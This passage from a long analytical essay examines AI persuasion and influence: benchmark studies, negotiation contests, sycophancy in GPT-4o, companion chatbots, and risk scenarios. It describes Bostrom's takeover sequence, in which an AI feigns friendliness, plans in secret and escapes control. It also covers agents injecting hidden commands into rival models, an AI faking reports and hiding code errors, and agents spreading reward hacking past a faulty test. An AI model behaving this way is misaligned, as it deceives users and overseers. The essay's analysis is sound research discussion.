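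Dementaviciute and colleagues come closest to adding influence to Krakauer's table. They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, from a small Llama model to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, along with one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. They checked whether the tests ranked the models in the same order. The average correlation between persuasion tests was only 0.25, excluding one unreliable test. If influence were a single ability and these tests measured it well, the correlation should be much higher.

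The correlation between persuasiveness and general ability depended on the task. It was 0.90 when models argued for an opinion, about zero when they played a con artist asking for money, and −0.57 when they had to convince someone of a false fact. The more capable models did badly at this last task mainly because they refused to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of defending it 64 per cent of the time, but when it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the typical model. Someone might be able to train these refusals away.

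These results have two weaknesses. The listener was nearly always another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, and what convinces it may not convince a person. The 15 models also span several years and a very wide range of sizes. Most of the tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, which seems to account for what little agreement there was. The same problem inflated Krakauer's general factor. Among the five strongest models, the persuasion tests showed no agreement.

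Influence therefore seems to be related to general ability but not just a by-product of it. Improving a model's knowledge and fluency will probably make it more persuasive, even if the developer does not intend it. But a modest amount of targeted training can make a model more persuasive than a large increase in general ability would, so someone who watched only mathematics and science scores could miss a small model trained to persuade.

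### Games and bargaining

Influencing people is harder in games and negotiations than in persuasion experiments, because the other side has its own goals and can gain by resisting. The best-known success is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Nobody has to keep a promise, so winning normally depends on getting others to trust you.

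Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The program predicted what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chose moves for Cicero and its partners that would benefit both. The language model then wrote messages to suit that plan, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much. In 40 online games against people who didn't know they were playing a machine, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

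A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), suggests that Cicero's success owed more to planning than to influence. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and humans and analysed the messages. Cicero usually won and played better moves, but it was worse than people at persuading and deceiving. A system can win a game about influence largely by solving problems, so winning such a game is an unreliable measure of either ability.

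Influence is easier to measure in bargaining, because a deal has a price. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in which people from many countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The AI negotiators then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm negotiators, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better overall, mostly because they reached more agreements. Dominant ones got a larger share when they reached a deal. Much the same is true of human negotiators. But some entrants won by methods that would not work on a person, such as hiding commands in their messages that made the other model reveal its strategy.

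### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who were paid to take part. Conversations in the debating trial lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a political chatbot for that long without being paid. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, the studies mostly relied on self-reported opinions, and the largest sum at stake was a few pounds. Someone whose opinion shifts 13 points on a scale may still vote the same way. A person deciding whether to change her pension has more reason to check what she hears than these participants did, and more people to ask.

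The experiments could also understate how much AI can influence people. A companion app can talk to the same person every day for a year, and nobody has measured whether the effects build up. People may also learn to resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) had some participants read a warning before the AI tried to change their minds, and reports that the warning helped.

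Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to post more than 1,000 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. In some conditions, another model first guessed the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. According to a draft report, the AI's success rate was three to six times that of ordinary users.

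The forum's users had not agreed to take part and did not know that the comments came from an AI, although the forum's rules required users to disclose this. In some comments the AI claimed personal experience, posing in one as a victim of rape and in another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, and they told the moderators about the experiment only when it was over. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. The experiment was realistic in a way that the paid experiments are not, but it relied on deceiving people who had come to the forum to argue in good faith, and other researchers cannot check its results.

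## Which dangers does each definition bring into view?

How people define intelligence affects which dangers they look for, though it doesn't make a machine more dangerous. They expect a more intelligent machine to be better at whatever they mean by intelligence, and they worry about how that ability could be used. Anyone watching only for an AI that could design weapons would have missed the comments that the Zurich researchers posted on Reddit, because those comments took no scientific brilliance.

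### Weapons, hacking and runaway research

Under the problem-solving definition, a more intelligent AI is a better scientist and engineer, so the dangers arise when it uses those abilities for harmful aims, either its own or those of the people who control it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that most discussion of AI risk has been about dangers like these. Criminals or terrorists might use AI to break into computer systems or develop biological weapons. A system with harmful aims of its own might suddenly act to gain a decisive advantage over people, possibly after deceiving them for a while.

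In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult's leader had enough influence to get trained scientists to make the gas and other followers to carry it onto the trains, but the scientists produced impure gas. An AI that corrected their chemistry could have made the attack far worse without changing anybody's mind.

The best-known account of how people might lose control of AI is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one of its chapters, sets out the steps. Researchers build an AI that helps improve itself, and it gets better at this until it does most of the work. It then makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the start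 so they can't resist.

Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning towards distant goals, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and making money. An AI could use social manipulation to win support, persuade its keepers to release it or steer people's decisions. An AI that was very good at AI research could start without social skills and give them to itself later.

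This seems plausible, since AI research includes research on persuasion. A machine that could do AI research could presumably make itself more persuasive with the method Hackenburg and colleagues used on a small model. It would still need people to practise on, or records of other conversations, and having a machine do the research wouldn't make people reply any faster.

Bostrom also calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so the AI would have to be better at manipulation than all the world's politicians, advertisers and swindlers together. Beating champion debaters in a chat window falls far short of that standard. But his scenario requires some deception long before the AI has any superpower, because the AI has to seem friendly while it prepares. If it were an excellent researcher but a poor liar, its developers might catch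 it at that stage. Even someone who worries only about runaway research therefore has a reason to test for deception early.

### Is charm part of intelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, thinks it is a mistake to separate charm from intelligence. He objects when people say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". He thinks the word "intelligence" makes them picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, when they should be comparing humans with other animals. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and nobody looking at them would have predicted that humans would build nuclear weapons. To those who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that intelligent people invented guns. He is therefore unimpressed by the claim that an AI on the internet could do nothing interesting without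 a robot body.

One reader asked whether everything that happens in the brain counts as intelligence. The brain also controls breathing, which nobody expects to improve with mathematical ability. Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines can't be charming, because whatever one physical system does, another might do too. But it doesn't show that getting better at mathematics will make a machine charming. The persuasion experiments suggest that the two abilities are related, but that training matters a lot.

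The comparison with animals is also weaker than it looks. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. Others in the reading group suggested that humans are powerful because they are good at storing and sharing knowledge, which would fit the finding that toddlers are far better than chimpanzees at copying but no better at physical puzzles. If that is right, AI systems that share everything they learn might be more worrying than a single brilliant system working alone.

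### Persuasion before superintelligence

On the influence definition, a more intelligent AI is better at changing what people believe and do. That ability could cause serious harm before any machine is an exceptional scientist. Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in 2020, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. His examples included tools that already existed in some form, such as recommendation algorithms, chatbots and software for testing political messages. He also imagined a "coach" that would study a person's past conversations and tell a human persuader what to say next.

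Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, and defences to improve too. He worried most about what ideological groups would do with the tools. Many people might use one on themselves to become more faithful to what they already believed, though few would use one to acquire absurd beliefs. He thought this would probably leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies and make societies worse at noticing and solving problems, including AI. He gave a 5 per cent chance that this matters more than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

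Kokotajlo's strangest example, which he admits is very unrealistic, shows how little the AI itself has to do in a takeover. As a joke, some people program a persuasion tool to make them want as many paperclips as possible. Because they now want paperclips, they keep using the tool on themselves so that they never stop wanting them. They then set out to conquer the world and fill it with paperclips. Kokotajlo would still call this an AI takeover, even though the tool has no goals and humans do all the planning.

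One critic replied that a movement for paperclips would lose to movements with more appealing aims, which are mostly aims people already have. Persuasion tools would then strengthen familiar religions and political causes instead of spreading alien goals. Another critic suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better way to put it. This seems the more likely outcome if rival groups can all buy similar tools, but Kokotajlo expected the largest groups to have the best tools because they would have the most money and data.

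### Companions and assistants

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) was more specific about what such systems would have to do, and described three levels of success. After talking to a highly persuasive AI, about half of people would trust it more than any other source for at least the next few days, even though they had been warned that it might lie to them and show them fake videos. A companion would, after some months, influence the opinions of about half its users as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner does. An assistant would be so reliable on everyday matters that about half its users would also trust it on questions they couldn't check, and let it choose their news.

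Barnes estimated how likely each was to be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave 15 per cent for the highly persuasive AI and 30 per cent each for the companion and the assistant, and called the numbers very made-up. She thought persuasion might come first mainly because it is easy to train. A developer can find out within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's mind, and Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. A developer could not test ten-year business plans on that scale.

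She also gave good reasons for doubt. People evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so they should have decent defences against strangers. The CIA's MKUltra programme, which looked for ways to control minds, had little success. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched parties between 2011 and 2017, fewer than one would expect if a short message could easily change political loyalties. Later experiments found that one conversation with an AI can shift people's opinions on particular policies, which are different from political loyalties, but those shifts mostly faded.

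Barnes therefore put more weight on how much time a persuader has with someone. A canvasser gets a few minutes with each voter, while a husband or wife gets years. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan similarly note in *Can AI persuade us?* that persuasion is no longer limited to fixed messages, because chatbots can respond to the person they are talking to. An AI can also influence people without anyone intending it. A developer who trains an assistant on customer ratings may get one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms their mistakes.

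Barnes thought that if persuasion became very effective, people might shut themselves and their children off from anyone who disagreed, for fear that a rival's AI would convert them. In the worst case, this could lead to stable authoritarian governments, or to groups that can no longer cooperate. But she rated this danger about a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing the wrong aims, and thought that about a quarter of those scenarios would also involve large-scale persuasion.

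### Losing influence without losing an argument

People could also lose influence without any AI trying to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. A government that depends on income tax needs citizens who can earn, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If it relied on taxes from AI companies' profits instead, it would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

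Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of the income that now lets them decide what companies produce. A firm that kept humans in charge would be slower and more expensive to run than one that didn't, so competition would force even reluctant managers to hand control to AI. Parents might stop paying to train children for jobs that were about to disappear, which would make the children even less competitive. AI companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

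In the mild outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Testing individual models before release would do little, because no single model causes the harm.

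In these scenarios, AI continues to advance while people decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to question, since millions of unemployed people who could still vote would have a motive and a means to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to weaken this resistance, because the same companies will be influencing voters and their governments. They may be right, but the outcome would then depend on politics as much as on technology.

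The influence definition makes this danger easier to notice because it directs attention to who can change what others do, but it doesn't explain the danger very well. In this scenario, people lose their position but keep their ability to persuade, and machines take over by doing useful work. An AI accountant can replace a human one without being persuasive. Patel's automated firms would fit the same pattern. This danger requires AI that can compete with people at nearly every job, though not a superhuman genius, so it may well come later than the dangers Barnes described.

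### The dog and the bone

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), doubt that an advantage in intelligence brings nearly as much power as these arguments assume. They accept that AI will become far better than people in many fields, but they distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge, from long-term strategy, such as running a country. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, while a national strategy may take decades to judge. Because people will have AI to help them with short-term work, the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term plans of its own and people who have AI engineers and advisers.

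The AI would need to be much better at strategy to win that contest, and Barak and Edelman think the world is too chaotic for it to gain such an advantage. A supercomputer easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but neither can predict much about a particular day next year. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to be similar, so that beyond some point extra intelligence hardly improves a plan.

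Long-term strategy is also hard to train. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, about 37 per cent of attempts will survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 will survive 1,000. An AI that learns only from the final result will therefore almost never have a successful 1,000-step attempt to learn from.

Barak and Edelman then go through Bostrom's list. They argue that hacking, technology and making money are work for engineers and middle managers, who don't usually rule countries. They add that self-improvement may be limited by hardware, if AI gets better mainly through more computing power. They discuss social manipulation briefly, writing that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows that being more intelligent brings "diminishing returns".

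They also cite the Swedish military scores, in which doctors did better on the cognitive test than the heads of large companies. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. One reader added that people with AI advisers would have a further advantage over an AI acting alone, because others would trust them more.

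The argument from leaders' scores is the weakest part of the case because intelligence can help even if most leaders are not exceptionally intelligent, as the leadership studies showed. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* adds that part of charisma is mental ability that people don't usually call intelligence, and the army's cognitive test may have missed it.

Several readers of the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* replied to its dog example. One observed that a person is much better than another dog at getting a bone away from a dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more. Another remarked that even a very clever speaker can't persuade a rock, because a listener has to be complex enough to be convinced. People, unlike dogs, can follow an argument, read a forged letter and look forward to a promotion, so a clever persuader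 has many more ways to influence them.

The more serious difficulty is that Barak and Edelman's best argument is about long-term plans, while a persuasive conversation lasts only minutes and the developer can measure the result. Barak and Edelman include marketing among the fields in which they expect AI to surpass people. Their argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI could guide a country through a twenty-year plot, but little reason to think that AI will be bad at selling things, raising money or winning votes.

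### Many conversations and human helpers

Even if returns diminish in each conversation, an AI can gain a great deal of influence by holding many conversations. Suppose a canvasser and an AI are equally persuasive, and each wins over one listener in a hundred. If the canvasser talks to 20 people a day and the AI talks to a million, the canvasser wins over one person every five days and the AI wins over 10,000 a day. Rival systems might win many of them back, as rival parties do now. That protection would fail if most people relied on the same assistant, because its slant would push them all the same way.

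Long relationships could matter even if each conversation had only a small effect. Barnes points out that an AI doesn't need to convince people permanently, as long as they come back before the effect wears off. If a weekly conversation moved someone 5 points and half of the accumulated change faded before the next one, the total would level off at 10 points, or at 50 if only a tenth faded each week. This assumes that the effects add up, which nobody has measured, and that people don't get bored or suspicious, which they may.

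An AI that could persuade people to act for it would not need a body or an army. Kokotajlo imagined a takeover that looked from outside like one group of people conquering the rest, with humans doing the fighting, research and accounting. Such an AI would have to keep its followers' trust, and any of them could change sides or talk to a journalist.

A persuasive AI might need only a few well-placed followers. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, and unusually easy ones, because people who expect AI to go well are more likely to end up running such companies. Persuading an enthusiast to give a successful system a little more authority is much easier than persuading him to betray his country. Boards, colleagues and regulators can restrain company heads, but they may be consulting the same system.

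### What each definition misses

Someone who thinks of intelligence as problem-solving may test a model for dangerous biology and hacking, find little, and conclude that it is safe. But even a model without unusual abilities could harm people if millions of them confided in it and it had an incentive to keep them talking or tell them what they like to hear.

Training an AI to solve problems could teach it to manipulate. One reply to Barak and Edelman describes an AI that writes software and is rewarded for how well the program seems to work in its first hours of use. It could earn the reward by writing good code, but also by hiding errors, faking user reports or manipulating users. If the developers find these tricks and train against them, the AI may learn to be honest, or to avoid only the tricks they can detect. The commenter's wild guess was a 40 per cent chance of this becoming a significant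 problem under current training methods. Testing whether the code worked might not reveal the problem, since the AI would have learned to make bad code look good.

The influence definition has a worse blind spot. A test of persuasion would rate the solver as harmless, even though the solver might find a fault in the software that controls a power grid, or help a willing terrorist make a weapon. Neither would require persuading the victims of anything. Another of the replies to Barak and Edelman suggested that a hostile superintelligence would avoid elaborate strategies and use its engineering skill to break into as many computers as possible. If it also stole money, it could pay people to do things it couldn't persuade them to do.

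The table sets out which definition makes each danger easier to see, and whether the AI has to persuade anyone.

| Danger | Definition that brings it into view | What the AI must do well | Must it persuade people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Problem-solving | Science and engineering | No, the user is already willing |
| Cyberattacks | Problem-solving | Find faults in software | Not necessarily |
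| Runaway AI research | Problem-solving | Improve AI systems | Perhaps, to hide its aims |
| Stronger ideologies | Influence | Find messages that work | Yes |
| Dependence on companions or assistants | Influence | Win trust over months | Yes, though nobody need intend it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Influence, but only in part | Compete with people at most jobs | No |

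## Has AI influence done harm without exceptional problem-solving ability?

Barnes and Kokotajlo expected persuasive AI to cause trouble before any machine became an exceptional scientist. That prediction is now partly testable, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. Some have clearly been influenced by systems that were mediocre at solving problems, but it is much harder to show that this harmed them.

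AI has influenced people since at least the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning people's sentences into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might ask whether she thought coming here would help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA did no known harm. It had no understanding of people or anything else, so its influence came almost entirely from what people read into it.

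### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the launch. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

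OpenAI did not intend its model to flatter users. It trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had only faint warning signs before launch. The model did well on the company's standard tests, which include mathematics and coding, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the model anyway. It has since called this the wrong decision. That admission was about how the model behaved, and OpenAI did not report how many people, if any, were harmed in those few days.

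### Attachment to a middling problem-solver

Many users were also fond of the ordinary versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). When OpenAI retired it again in February 2026, more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. One woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry (Small, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, 2026). Others tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

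OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which is half a million people in a user base of 500 million. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since most users don't pay and so couldn't choose it.

GPT-4o was by then far from the best problem-solver. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and on its page *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*, the model scores 129 and ranks 85th of 165. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147. Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so GPT-4o was about fifteen months behind o3. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o because ChatGPT was by then using a newer version than the one Epoch AI tested.

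Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) gives an example of weak problem-solving. In a well-known puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching. GPT-4o also advised switching in an altered version, where the host offers another door without opening any and switching makes no difference.

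GPT-4o did better in users' votes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that its March 2025 version was second only to Gemini 2.5 on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. In October it was still tied for second on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, with 1,440 points to the leader's 1,451, which means that voters would prefer the leader only about 52 per cent of the time. Liking an answer is a much weaker response than grieving for a model, but neither seems to require the model to be among the best at solving problems.

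### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people.

Because the behaviour is rare, small detection errors can distort the estimate. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 per cent, and the detector catches all of those users but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The measured rate would be about 0.15 per cent, and about two thirds of the people flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that small changes in method can alter the figures substantially. A detector can also miss people. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, since someone may be very fond of a chatbot and still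 see her friends.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

The most serious allegations concern Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on the chatbots, that one of them had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship, and that the company had designed its product in a way that endangered children. Other families brought similar suits.

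In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would justify a trial if they were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court will decide what caused the deaths.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Chatbots have so many users that some tragedies will follow conversations with them by coincidence. Among 500 million people, the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year would mean about 45,000 deaths every year, even if chatbots had no effect. So a list of users who died, however terrible, can't show that chatbots raise the risk. Records of the conversations are better evidence in a particular case because they show whether the chatbot encouraged the person or tried to get them help, though not what the person would have done without it.

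Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out an AI companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense use had slightly lower wellbeing, which the researchers linked mainly to spending less time with others in person. But they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they couldn't rule out that some people turned to the chatbot after losing friends. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer again, and they may have differed from those who did.

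In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels on these measures.

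This is the study's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how long each person used ChatGPT. Use averaged about five minutes a day and ranged from one to 28. A man whose marriage broke down during the study might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The randomised comparisons gave less alarming results. At equal time spent, the engaging voice left people less dependent than text did, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Conversations on assigned personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on topics they chose freely.

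The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop. The choice of comparison can even reverse the conclusion. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), one study found that an AI companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube and about as well as talking to a stranger, while another found that it helped less than texting a fellow participant every day. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used word games as its comparison, which at least separates the effect of a companion from that of a daily activity on a screen.

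### Same ability, warmer manner

The best evidence comes from a trial that varied a chatbot's manner without changing the underlying model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones, to make it seek relationships more or less. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

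People found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones but became more attached to them. They were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future by about the same amount. They also found the warm versions 11 points more engaging at first, but this gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session, even though they still wanted the chatbot. The most attractive version was only moderately warm, because people disliked the most effusive one.

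Kirk and colleagues detected no change, good or bad, in people's emotional and social health after a month of using the warm versions. That is fairly good news for the typical user, but it doesn't rule out rare disasters. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no such case, but 500 million users would include 50,000. The evidence supports the claim that modest systems can gain real influence over people, but it doesn't prove that they caused the worst harms alleged in the lawsuits.

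### How cheating spreads between AI agents

Influence between AI systems is easier to study, because a researcher can run thousands of identical agents and change one thing at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

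Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. The table shows how the code and labels affected them.

| What the agent saw | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% after seeing only honest work |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
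| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2% without one |

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated, compared with 12 after an honest agent posted a warning and 2 after a second warning. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

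The cheaters influenced other agents without needing to persuade them. When a cheater recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. The effect didn't depend much on having a teammate either. Agents cheated in 72 of 84 cases when the cheat was presented as their own earlier attempt, and in all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. Vaid thinks agents treat the accepted label as permission, but allows that the record may simply show them a method that works. Both probably matter, so the influence here is closer to setting a precedent than to making an argument.

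The cheating didn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent of agents over three rounds on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Every task was a programming exercise, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in real work.

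### Influence that people grant

A canvasser needs skill to win over a hostile stranger, but the man's family doctor may change his mind with one sentence because he has trusted her for years. Much of a chatbot's influence seems closer to the doctor's. AI systems beat elite debaters in the persuasion trials through skill, but Barry's wife had presumably not been out-argued.

Habit and availability build this kind of influence. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later and telling it more about themselves. A companion is also always available to respond. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that this may help someone with depression or anxiety. It also makes the companion the easiest one to ask about everything else. Trust matters too, though the evidence is only a correlation. In the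 OpenAI and MIT study, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 200 American adults conducted in April 2026. Of these, 89 per cent said they had dealt with an AI that seemed socially intelligent, nearly always a chatbot, and 63.5 per cent agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence. The respondents had just read a definition of the term, and an online sample of 200 can't represent the whole country.

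When asked what made AI agents seem socially intelligent, people most often mentioned handling a conversation well, sounding human and grasping the situation. The categories that the researchers drew from the answers did not include persuasiveness. People who rated AI agents as more socially intelligent were also more willing to use them for themselves. If seeming socially intelligent makes people more willing to use a system, then a system can gain users by seeming to understand people, as ELIZA did, whether or not it actually understands them.

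Skill and trust are not fully separate, since the warm manner in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was a way of winning trust. But this skill was very easy to produce, because the researchers could turn the warmth up or down in an otherwise identical model.

### Which tests would have given warning

No problem-solving test would have predicted these cases. ELIZA would have scored about zero, and the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on the tests OpenAI ran.

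A persuasion test would not have done much better. A flattering chatbot would probably score low on one, because it agrees with people and leaves their opinions unchanged or slightly firmer. A single conversation may also be too short to reveal the problem. Kirk and colleagues had another group of people talk to the same chatbots just once, and a month later the warm versions had made no difference to their interest in AI companionship.

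Testing a model's tendencies is more promising than testing its abilities. A simple check could have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April update, and the company added one afterwards. It later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Kirk and colleagues needed no human volunteers to score 100 models on relationship-seeking behavior, which they found rose steadily from 2023 to 2025. But a developer has to think of the right check and then run it, and OpenAI had no check for flattery before the update even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

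Most of Vaid's agents followed the rule until they saw another agent break it, so they would have passed even a test of inclination if tested alone. Testing them in teams would have exposed the problem. A developer could test how a Character.AI companion responds when a teenager mentions suicide, and fix dangerous replies without waiting for proof that they had caused a death.

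## Which capability levels trigger concern under company and government rules?

AI companies have rules that make a model's release depend on tests, and some governments now expect companies to have such rules. Most of these rules specify in some detail how good a model may become at biology or hacking before its developer has to act, but they are much vaguer about its ability to influence people.

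### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold consists of a level of ability, a test for it and a response the developer has promised in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each ability the company tracks. A model is "High" in biology if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

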